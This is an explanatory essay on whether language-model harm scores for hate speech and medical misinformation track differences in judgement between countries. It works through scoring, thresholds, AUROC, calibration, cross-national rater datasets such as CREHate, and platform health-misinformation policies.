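# Do language models' harm scores track local cultural sensitivity? Medical misinformation and hate speech

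## What is a harm score, and what would it mean for one to track local sensitivity?

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, videos and podcasts that break an online platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. The rules, usually called policies, cover content such as hate speech, harassment, incitement to violence and medical misinformation, and content that breaks one of them is called a violation. Human moderators still make many of the decisions, but no platform can hire enough people to review everything, so machine-learning models sort the material first and increasingly make the decisions too. Meta, for example, is cutting back on contract moderators and will rely on AI systems instead, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

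Such a model produces a harm score, typically a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimated probability that a piece of content breaks a given rule. Large platforms tend to write one set of rules for the whole world, but people in different countries disagree about what counts as hateful or dangerously false. The question is whether the scores follow those disagreements. It comes from *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models* (Chan, Redondo García and colleagues, 2023), a study of podcast moderation in which a US-trained model's scores differed most between American and foreign content for hate and medical misinformation. The question is hard to answer because scores can also differ between countries for reasons unrelated to local judgement.

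### From text to a number

Training starts with raters, who label each example as a violation or not, following a written policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service this way. OpenAI's policy on hateful content counts threats and derogatory stereotypes as undesired, but not neutral mentions of a group or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. A neural network then turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a last step turns the vector into a score.

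That last step is often a logistic regression. If *x* is the vector, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The quantity w·x + b is called the log-odds and can be any number; the formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 give a score of 0.5, and log-odds of about 2.2 give 0.9. Training adjusts the weights until texts labelled as violations tend to score high and other texts low. The score estimates the probability that those raters, applying that policy, would have called the text a violation, not how harmful the text is. So it matters a good deal who the raters were and where they lived.

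A general-purpose language model can produce a score without the extra layer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave models each item as a multiple-choice question, where A meant flagging the content and B meant leaving it alone, and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. The score is A's probability divided by the sum of both. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

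Harm scores exist only for the rules that somebody chose to model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories, including hate and threatening hate but not medical misinformation. Anyone studying scores for medical misinformation therefore has to train or prompt a different model.

### From a number to a decision

A platform sets a threshold and acts on any post whose harm score is at or above it. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that scores content from 0 to 100, and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A post that scores 50 is unsafe under the strict and moderate settings but acceptable under the loose one, although the model's output is the same in all three.

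A platform can act on a harm score without removing content. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes systems at Google in which a model clears content that is very probably harmless, moves the worst material to the front of the queue, and leaves borderline cases to people. On a live queue covering more than twenty policies, one prompt caught 95.1% of the violations and reduced the number of items human raters had to review by 41.5%.

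Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A lower threshold catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying, but only for content from Israel and Gaza. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, records that this removed more content and raised the risk of wrongful removals. Moderation thus differed sharply by place, even though no post received a different score.

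### Ranking and calibration

A set of scores can be good in two separate ways. The scores can rank violations above harmless posts, and they can be accurate as probabilities.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a model's scores rank violations above non-violations. The curve plots the share of violations the model catches against the share of non-violations it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

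Take two violations with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless posts with 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a violation with a harmless post. The violation scores higher in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Now add 0.15 to every score. The violations move to 0.95 and 0.55, the harmless posts to 0.65 and 0.25, and since the order is the same, AUROC is still 0.75. But suppose the threshold is 0.6. Before the change the platform removed one post, a violation. Now it removes two, and one of them is harmless. Moving the threshold up to 0.75 would bring back exactly the old decisions. (Scores stop at 1, so near the top of the scale one has to add the constant to the log-odds instead. That leaves the order alone too.)

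So AUROC does not measure how strict a model is overall, but it can change when scores rise for only some of the content. If the posts at 0.8 and 0.5 in the original example are American and those at 0.4 and 0.1 are Australian, adding 0.2 to the Australian scores puts every violation above every harmless post. AUROC over all four posts rises from 0.75 to 1, although the ordering within each country was already perfect and has not changed. A shift in one group's scores can also lower the overall AUROC. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose scores for one group of comments are all too high, so that harmless comments from that group outscore violations from elsewhere while AUROC within the group stays high.

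Borkan and colleagues call this a score shift. AUROC can miss a small shift, so they add a measure that compares violations only with violations. It is one half minus the probability that a random violation from the rest scores higher than a random violation from the group. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no shift. They also note that not every difference between two score distributions is a harmful bias. Here, a difference might reflect a real disagreement between countries.

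When a working system changes, its scores don't all shift by the same amount. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers or a changelog. When other researchers ran a standard set of prompts through a later version, around 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. One prompt listed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The later version was mostly more lenient, but a single average would have hidden the exceptions.

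The second sense of "good" is calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the posts it scores at 0.7 are violations, about 20% of those at 0.2, and so on. The standard summary is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group the posts by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of violations, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

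A model can rank well and be badly calibrated. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model with no training on the task scored 142,658 comments and reached a respectable AUROC of 0.79. But when it gave a comment a score of 0.97, on average only 49% of human raters had called the comment toxic. Hu found overconfidence in all six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*. A simple partial remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Fitting one constant per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the models' verdicts or how they ranked items by confidence.

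Calibration also depends on how much of the content is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on that dataset, a comment with that score has 9 to 1 odds of being toxic. On a forum where only one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Real rates can be far lower still. Markov and colleagues found threatening hate in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled.

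Comparing models with people requires a common scale. The natural human counterpart of a harm score is the share of raters who call a post a violation, and *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) treats the two as the same, equating a Perspective score of 0.6 with six raters out of ten. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading and argue that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters. Their argument seems stronger, at least for scores that nobody has checked against raters on the content in question. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the company's newer scores as closer to probabilities, but OpenAI also warns developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

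### One model or two

Platforms organise moderation by market, which here means a country treated as one unit for moderation and staffing. Local sensitivity is the difference between one country's judgement of an item and other countries' judgement of it. If Americans and Australians are equally appalled by a post, local sensitivity is zero, however appalled they are.

A "shift" in harm scores can mean a difference between two sets of content or between two models. Suppose a single US-trained model scores American violations higher than foreign ones. The model may have absorbed American norms, but the two sets contain different posts, and the American violations may just have been more blatant or more like the examples in the training data. If a US-trained model and an Australian-trained model score the same posts, any gap must come from the models. That gap may still only reflect a difference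 in strictness, which a different threshold would cancel.

From here on, tracking means that the differences between two countries' models follow, item by item, the differences between those countries' human judgements. Testing for it requires people from both countries to judge the same posts, and neither comparison includes such judgements. A high AUROC on home content is not enough either, because a model can achieve it entirely on violations that people in any country would recognise.

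### Four posts

Suppose raters in the US and Australia judge the same four posts, two from each country. The table gives the share of raters who see a violation in each post. Its last three columns show three possible results for a pair of models, each calculated as the US-trained model's score minus the Australian-trained model's score.

| Post | Origin | US raters | Australian raters | Human difference | Stricter US model | Higher scores for home posts | Tracking |
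|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | US | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Australia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Australia | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Slope | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raters in the two countries disagree sharply about posts 1 and 2, in opposite directions. Both groups average 0.5 over the four posts, so the averages alone don't show this disagreement.

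We can test for tracking by regressing the model differences on the human differences, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts the model difference from the human difference. Because the human differences average zero, the slope is the sum of each post's human difference times its model difference, divided by the sum of the squared human differences, which is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. For the stricter US model, the products are 0.08, −0.08, 0 and 0, so the slope is 0, and the constant gap of 0.2 appears in the intercept. When each model gives higher scores to posts from its own country, the products are the same and the slope is again 0. In the tracking column, the products are 0.08, 0.08, 0 and 0, so the slope is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

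A slope of 0.5 means that the models differ in the same direction as the people, but by half as much. The size of the slope is reliable only if the scores are well calibrated, because an overconfident model exaggerates the differences. Four posts can only illustrate the arithmetic. A real test needs many posts and a crossed design, in which every country's raters and every country's model judge every post.

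The example also shows that comparing a single model's scores for American and Australian posts can be badly misleading. Suppose the Australian-trained model gives every post 0.5. If the US-trained model is merely stricter, it gives every post 0.7, so there is no gap between the two countries' posts. If it boosts home posts, it gives the American posts 0.7 and the Australian ones 0.3, which is a large gap without any tracking. If it tracks local sensitivity, it gives the American posts 0.7 and 0.3 and both Australian posts 0.5. Each country's posts then average 0.5, so there is no gap in the only case where the models follow local judgement. This happens because the example was built so that the two disagreements between American and Australian raters cancel out. If American raters had been harsher than Australians on both American posts, tracking would also have produced a gap, and the US-trained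 model's scores alone could not have distinguished it from a boost for home posts.

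## Why do people in different countries disagree about hate speech?

The human ratings needed for a crossed design already exist for hate speech. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents them in a dataset called CREHate, with raters from Australia, the UK, Singapore, the US and South Africa. The five countries' verdicts matched on little more than half of the posts. Some of the disagreement arises because raters don't know what a post refers to, and some because they understand it but judge it differently. Much of it would remain even if all the raters lived in one country.

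### Knowing what a post refers to

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, showed 300 memes to people in the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China, with the captions translated into each country's main language. One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German raters considered it hate speech. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about refugees followed. A reader who doesn't know about that night has little reason to object to the caption.

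People in other countries can also be unfamiliar with a slur. One Australian post in CREHate complains about special treatment for "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal people. Most raters in Australia, the UK and South Africa called it hate, but most in the US and Singapore did not. Raters could also answer "I don't know", and their use of that option suggests that unfamiliarity is a problem. Australians chose it 14% of the time for South African posts but only 5% of the time for Australian ones. South Africans chose it 8% of the time for Australian posts and 4% for their own. Translation doesn't always help. Indonesian raters who worked on *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test cases for Southeast Asian languages, pointed out that some insults have no equivalent in another language.

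Countries also differ in which groups are targets of hatred. Lee and colleagues asked people in each country which groups are usually targeted and what words are used against them. The answers led to posts about Lebanese Australians, Roma and Pakistanis in Britain, Malays and Filipinos in Singapore, and Afrikaners in South Africa. Someone from another country may not know the stereotypes about these groups.

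Local knowledge doesn't always make people stricter. A Singaporean post calls the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Most Australian and British raters thought this was hate speech, but most Singaporean raters did not.

### Tone, and where to draw the line

Two people can know every word in a post and still interpret it differently. "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?", a British comment in CREHate, can read as mockery of gay people or as a silly joke. People also differ on how offensive swear words are. Some readers take a line of slang about somebody's "ex hoes" as an insult to women, while for others the word has lost most of its force.

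People who agree on a post's meaning and tone may still disagree about how bad it has to be to count as hate. In HateXplain, raters sorted about 20,000 posts into hateful, offensive and normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), 42.6% of all disagreement among them was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. This shows that the two categories are hard to separate, but HateXplain doesn't record where its raters lived, so it can't show whether the distinction varies by country. *Multi3Hate* comes closer to showing a difference between countries, as American raters called 51% of the memes hate speech and Chinese raters 63%.

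Giving people a shared definition only slightly reduces their disagreement. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, 2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments in English, and gave half of them a definition of extremely offensive language. Differences between world regions were somewhat smaller in that half, but still clear.

### What the law forbids

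Germany and the US are the standard contrast. The German Criminal Code punishes insult, defamation and incitement to hatred (sections 185, 187 and 130) with fines or prison. The US has no hate speech law, and its constitution broadly protects even false and offensive speech. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but not in the US. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) connects the German bans to a postwar constitution that puts human dignity first, whereas the American tradition gives priority to liberty.

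Germans and Americans gave similar ratings of how hateful invented posts were in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025). The 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans in the study saw eight posts each, and in both countries people found over 60% of the posts at least somewhat hateful. About 87% of Germans and 83% of Americans rated "Women should be killed" as very or extremely hateful. In *Multi3Hate*, too, the US and Germany agreed more often than any other pair of countries, on 78% of the memes, although all raters there used the same United Nations definition of hate speech.

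Countries differ more on what a platform should do about hate speech. Theocharis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a single post, modelled on an example from X's rules. The post called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. In the US, 56.1% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, compared with 82.1% in France. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that 29% of Americans would let users post offensive content to criticise groups of people, compared with 15% of Germans and 9% of Brazilians.

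The same post can therefore produce quite different gaps between countries depending on whether raters are asked "Is this hateful?" or "Should this come down?" A model trained on answers to one question will not necessarily fit answers to the other.

Even on removal, gaps within a country can be as large as gaps between countries. Theocharis and colleagues also asked people to weigh free speech against protection from harm. Americans near the protective end of that scale were 30 percentage points more likely to support removal or suspension than those near the free-speech end, compared with a 26-point gap between the US and France.

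### How often the five countries agreed

CREHate has 1,580 posts in English. Lee and colleagues took 980 of them from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered 150 more from each of the other four countries, using Reddit and the comments under YouTube news videos. Five raters from each country labelled every post as hate or non-hate, and the majority vote became that country's label. In all, 1,061 people took part.

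Raters were instructed to label posts from their own cultural perspective, but also to "think how the people from your nationality would think". The labels are therefore partly guesses about other people's opinions. If raters relied on a stereotype of their own country, the labels may exaggerate the differences between countries.

All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. One country stood alone on 25.5%, which leaves 18.3% with a split of three against two. Five countries make ten pairs. A split of four against one leaves six of those pairs in agreement, and a split of three against two leaves four, so average agreement between two countries is

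0.562 + 0.6 × 0.255 + 0.4 × 0.183 = 0.788.

Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and the UK). Agreement was lower on posts from outside the American collection (76.2%) than on posts from within it (80.5%), as expected if local references cause some of the disagreement.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether agreement between countries tracked an index of cultural distance, which combines survey measures of national values. The correlation was −0.658, so countries further apart on the index agreed less. But this result mostly reflects Singapore, whose four pairs have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six pairs are all below 0.5. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agrees with it least. Ten pairs from five countries are too few to conclude much about cultural distance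 in general.

### Is it more than individual noise?

With five raters per country, two countries will often disagree by chance. Suppose 60% of people in each country think a post is hateful. There is then a 68% chance that most of a country's five raters will call it hateful, and the two groups of raters will reach different verdicts 43% of the time.

To estimate how much disagreement to expect by chance, Lee and colleagues pooled each post's 25 ratings, regardless of the raters' nationality, and drew two random groups of five. They calculated how often the two groups' majority verdicts matched across the whole dataset, and repeated this 100,000 times. Agreement averaged 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

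If nationality made no difference, agreement between nearly all pairs of countries should fall between about 0.79 and 0.83, as it does for pairs of random groups. The real pairs are more spread out. Agreement between Australia and the UK was 3.2 standard deviations above the random average. The UK and Singapore were 5.0 standard deviations below it, and Singapore and South Africa were 8.4 below. Individual noise can't plausibly explain these gaps, because the random groups contain the same individuals.

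Sorting people by country increased disagreement by only about two percentage points on average, from about 19% of posts between random groups to 21.2% between pairs of countries. For Singapore and South Africa, the increase was seven points. *Multi3Hate* shows a larger effect, with average agreement of 79% between random groups, 74% between countries, and only 67% between the US and India. But its raters read the memes in different languages, so translation may have contributed.

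Nor does the test show that culture is the cause. The five groups of raters in CREHate differed in other ways:

| Country | Recruitment platform | Raters in their twenties | Largest racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | White, 68% |
| UK | Prolific | 28% | White, 89% |
| US | Amazon Mechanical Turk | 3% | White, 87% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | Black, 77% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | Asian, 100% |

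Singapore, the country that stands out most, is also the only one whose raters came from the Tictag platform. Randomly regrouping raters mixes nationality, platform, age and race together, so it can't show which of them matters.

### The reasons researchers gave

Two members of Lee's team examined 400 of the 692 posts that the countries disagreed about, looking for likely causes. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Among the more specific reasons, sarcasm was the most common, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and posts that were incomplete without background knowledge. Personal bias and missing background were more common in the newly collected posts, while swearing and wordplay were more common in the American collection.

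These explanations are the authors' guesses, made without asking the raters. They assumed personal bias largely because a post was about politics or another divisive subject. The categories also describe the post more than the reader. For example, "sarcasm" explains why a post is easy to misread, but not why Singaporeans and South Africans would read it differently.

Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who spoke Hindi and English and had ties to both India and the US, showed them memes that people in the two countries disagreed about, and asked why. Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms accounted for 53.6% of the reasons. History, politics and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries accounted for another 31%, and ambiguity for only 10.3%.

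Much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies probably comes from their methods. People chosen for their knowledge of two cultures will tend to give cultural answers when asked why those cultures disagree. Agreement also varied by topic, averaging 78% between countries for memes about religion and 61% for memes about transgender people. The US and China agreed on only 42% of the memes about transgender people.

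### Does a country have one view?

A majority vote gives each country a single verdict even when its raters are split three to two. To measure agreement within each country, Lee and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.46 in the US, 0.43 in the UK, 0.41 in Australia, 0.35 in South Africa and 0.34 in Singapore. These values are low, though typical of research on hate speech. If half of all ratings are "hate", an alpha of 0.34 means that two Singaporean raters disagree roughly a third of the time.

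In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) compared individual raters in CREHate and found that Singaporeans agreed less with each other than with Americans. This doesn't rule out a distinct Singaporean view, because Singaporeans can agree more often with Americans just because Americans are more united. If 60% of Singaporeans and 90% of Americans consider a post hateful, two Singaporeans agree with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a Singaporean and an American agree with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The countries differ by 30 percentage points in this example, but the majority label is "hate" in both. The share of raters in each country who call a post hateful is therefore a better measure than the majority label for testing whether models track local sensitivity.

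The targets of hate speech can also differ by language within one country, as they did in Singapore. In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) analysed English, Chinese and Malay comments from 2025 on mostly Singaporean pages and channels. A language model identified 3,323 hateful comments among 1.76 million that mentioned one of eleven groups. Hateful comments in English targeted a wide range of groups, most often Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people. Those in Chinese concentrated on Chinese Singaporeans and mainland Chinese, and those in Malay on religion and LGBTQ people.

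Ferrara measured these differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.25 for the choice of target but only 0.08 for the comments' moral language, which was mainly about purity and degradation in all three languages. Moral language may vary more across countries. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) found that hateful tweets in Portuguese and Persian emphasized unfairness more, while those in English and Italian emphasized degradation more. However, they relied on a single annotator for every language except Portuguese.

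The Singapore audit measures what people write, not what they find hateful, and the model was given the Chinese and Malay comments in machine translation. Still, the audit is a reason to ask whose opinion a "Singaporean" label represents. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslim, but only about 5% of CREHate's Singaporean raters were, so the majority who rated the post about "holier than thou" Malays as not hateful were mostly non-Malay.

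People within the same country or community can also disagree. *SEAHateCheck*'s Indonesian raters came from two cities and disagreed about whether the ordinary word "dan" was too formal for a social media post. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes differing attitudes to reclaimed slurs within the communities that the slurs target.

### How much does country explain?

In the offensiveness ratings that Davani and colleagues collected, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between larger regions for 0.7%. Personal values explained some of the differences between individuals. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, but a country's average level of this concern had no clear effect. The study may understate the differences between countries because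 all participants had to be fluent in English, which makes them an unusual group in many of the 21 countries.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets, including CREHate and Davani and colleagues' ratings. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, which puts Australia, the UK and the US in the same zone. In simplified form, their model is

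rating = constant + zone + rater + item + error,

where "rater" is how strict a person is and "item" how severe a post is. They first fitted the model without the zone, then added it and checked how much of the variation between raters it explained. They did the same with demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity.

Zone improved predictions beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, CREHate among them, but the effect there was small:

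| Dataset | Demographics alone | Zone alone | Zone, after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) | 1.1% |
| Davani and colleagues | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The figures are shares of the variation between raters, not of all variation in the ratings, so they aren't comparable with the 2.9% above. The two rows also differ partly because the studies recorded different demographics. Davani and colleagues did not record ethnicity, so demographics can explain less of the variation in their data. In CREHate, a rater's ethnicity nearly identifies their country, so the demographic figure probably includes some of the effect of nationality.

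A more serious problem with reading these numbers as a measure of local sensitivity is that the zone term measures only whether people from a zone are stricter or more lenient overall. It can't represent a zone that is stricter about one post and more lenient about another. In the earlier example of four posts, both groups of raters had the same average, so nationality would explain nothing in this model. Zones can therefore have large disagreements about particular posts even when the zone effect is small.

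In a second analysis, Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual posts. They divided countries into four broad groups by their values and called an item culturally sensitive if it was likely that only one group would consider it unsafe. In CREHate, 174 of 1,562 posts (11.1%) qualified. Singapore, the only country from its group in the dataset, was the one that objected in 92 of them.

Some of these posts will be noise because the threshold is low. Under the formula, a post qualifies as culturally sensitive if three of five Singaporeans call it hate but only one of five South Africans and four of the fifteen remaining raters do. If one Singaporean changed their mind, the post would no longer qualify. Raising the probability cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the share of culturally sensitive items across the datasets from roughly 10% to about 3%. The analysis also leaves out posts that only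 one group considers harmless.

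## Why does medical misinformation depend on place when medical facts do not?

The US-trained model tested by Chan and colleagues scored American and foreign podcasts differently for medical misinformation as well as for hate. Nationality unsurprisingly plays some part in judgments of hate, because people often disagree about what a hateful post means or how offensive it is. The difference for medical misinformation seems more surprising, because whether gargling with salt water prevents COVID-19 has the same answer in Saudi Arabia as in Sweden.

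Part of the explanation may be that raters who label a post as medical misinformation judge not only whether the claim is false, but also whether it is a rumour they already know, how much harm it would do in their country, and whether the platform's rules forbid it. Whether a claim is false mostly doesn't depend on place, but the other three judgements can vary with outbreaks, approved treatments, traditional medicine, trust in authorities and politics.

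### Four judgements behind one label

Even the truth of a medical claim can depend on place if the claim is about a place. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) produced false claims about 195 countries by inserting names into templates. One template reports two cases of Marburg virus, which causes a disease similar to Ebola. This is false for most countries most of the time, but true during a small outbreak. The truth can also take time to establish. *COVID-19–Related Infodemic and Its Impact on Public Health* rated 2,276 rumours and similar reports from the first months of 2020, judging 82% false and 9% correct.

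Few raters can check a medical claim themselves, so they rely on what they remember from the news or from fact-checkers. This makes it easier for them to spot a falsehood that has already circulated in their own country. Software can have the same problem. Khan and colleagues tested a system that searched the web for evidence before classifying a claim as true or false, and it tended to do best on claims from the region where people speak the search language. Its accuracy was low in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little material online.

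The harm from a false medical claim depends on how many people see it, how many believe it, what they do as a result, and what care they can get if they fall ill. A false cure for malaria is more dangerous where malaria is common and clinics are far away than where only a few returning travellers have the disease.

If we count recognising a rumour as part of noticing that it is false, the share of raters who flag a post is

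P(flag) = P(sees that it is false) × P(thinks it harmful enough) × P(thinks the rules forbid it),

where the second and third probabilities apply only to raters who answered yes to the earlier questions. Suppose 95% of raters in one country know that a claim is false, but only 60% in another. In both countries, 80% of those who know think the claim harmful enough, and 90% of those think the rules forbid it. Then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 68% of raters flag the post in one country and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43% in the other. The gap is 25 percentage points, although the two countries agree about harm and about the rules. It still counts as local sensitivity. A model could track this difference perfectly and would then be reproducing a gap in people's knowledge.

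### Rules that refer to local health authorities

YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bans content that contradicts the guidance of local health authorities and poses "a serious risk of egregious harm". Several of its rules therefore depend on the country. The vaccine rules cover only vaccines that are currently approved and in use. Content can also break the rules by recommending certain cancer treatments that local authorities haven't approved, or by contradicting those authorities on the safety of abortion. Other bans name particular substances, such as turpentine and Miracle Mineral Solution, and are the same everywhere.

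Spotify's *platform rules* also refer to local authorities, but their vaccine example covers only the suggestion that locally approved vaccines are designed to cause death. A podcast that blamed an approved vaccine for infertility would clearly break YouTube's rules but would not match Spotify's example.

In an earlier version of its policy, YouTube also measured content against guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). The difference matters when a national authority and the WHO disagree, which can happen for political reasons. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread*, a study of COVID-19 misinformation, describes how Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, began promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after Donald Trump supported it.

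Suppose a health ministry recommends such a drug, the WHO advises against it, and the risk is serious enough for the policy to apply. Under the earlier wording, a video promoting the drug broke the rules by contradicting the WHO, and a video warning against it broke them by contradicting the ministry. Under the current wording, only the warning breaks the rules there, while only the promotion breaks them in a neighbouring country whose ministry agrees with the WHO. A classifier that reads the transcript without knowing which ministry's guidance applies can't label a video correctly in both countries.

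What counts as medical misinformation also depends on the date. YouTube has retired its separate COVID-19 policies, and it warns that its rules may lag behind new guidance. Two raters who label the same video a year apart may disagree because they applied different rules.

### A vaccine claim in Nigeria and the US

One claim Khan and colleagues used is that an HPV vaccine developed in Nigeria causes infertility. HPV, the human papillomavirus, is the main cause of cervical cancer. A simpler claim, that the HPV vaccine causes infertility, could be posted in both Nigeria and the US.

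The claim is false in both countries, and raters in both would probably recognise it, or something like it, because rumours about vaccines spread widely. The harm is likely to be greater in Nigeria. Parents who believe the claim may refuse the vaccine in either country, but far fewer women in Nigeria get the screening that can catch many early signs of cervical cancer. The claim has the same status under the rules in both places, because both countries have approved HPV vaccines and YouTube lists false claims about infertility among its examples of banned content.

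Raters who apply YouTube's policy should therefore label the post the same way in Nigeria and the US, but those who score how dangerous it is might reasonably score it higher in Nigeria. If a Nigerian-trained model and a US-trained model gave the post very different scores, we would need to know whether the raters behind the training data had applied the policy or scored the danger.

### A home remedy in Saudi Arabia and Sweden

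For *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries*, Singh, Lima and colleagues (2022) showed eleven false claims to more than 18,000 people in June and July 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. Nearly 90% of respondents in Saudi Arabia had come across one of the claims, about salt-water gargling, compared with around 20% in Sweden.

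Saudi respondents were also more likely to find the rumours believable. Averaged over all eleven claims, more than 31% of them did, compared with about 7% of Swedes. If those averages hold for the gargling claim among people who had seen it, then 28% of Saudis (0.9 × 0.31) had seen it and found it believable, compared with 1.4% of Swedes (0.2 × 0.07). This is a rough estimate, and people who find a claim believable don't necessarily act on it.

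Salt water is harmless in itself, but people who think it protects them may give up other precautions. Singh and colleagues cite a case in South Korea, where churchgoers sprayed salt water into each other's mouths and kept meeting, and tens of people caught the virus. The claim could do similar damage in Saudi Arabia or Sweden during an outbreak, but almost none when the virus isn't circulating. Singh and colleagues also suggest that people with poor access to health care are more open to unconventional remedies.

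YouTube's current rules would probably treat the claim the same way in both countries. The policy doesn't name salt water as a substance, so a video would have to contradict local guidance and pose a serious risk to violate it. The correct label under the policy may be the same in both countries even though the claim's familiarity and likely harm differ sharply between them.

### What people believe, country by country

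In the 40 countries that Singh and colleagues surveyed, between 6% and 37% of people found the rumours believable, and the share was generally higher in poorer countries. The link between income and exposure varied more by rumour. The claim that drinking water every 15 minutes prevents infection was better known in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.70 with income per person), while the claim that 5G networks help spread the virus was better known in richer ones (0.52). More than half of respondents had heard each of three vaccine conspiracy theories, with no clear difference between rich and poor countries.

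*Credibility of vaccine-related content on Twitter during COVID-19 pandemic* also found fairly small differences between countries in the share of vaccine misinformation. Misinformation made up 6.8% of vaccine tweets from the US, 6.1% from Nigeria and 7.5% from France, but only about 4% from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The study collected tweets using English keywords, so its figures may not be representative for countries where most people tweet in another language.

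Some rumours were also more strongly linked to behaviour than others. In the survey by Singh and colleagues, a one-unit increase in how believable people found the vaccine rumours was associated with a 12-percentage-point lower probability of accepting a COVID-19 vaccine. Finding home remedies believable had no such association. These are correlations, so people who already distrusted vaccines may have found the rumours easier to believe.

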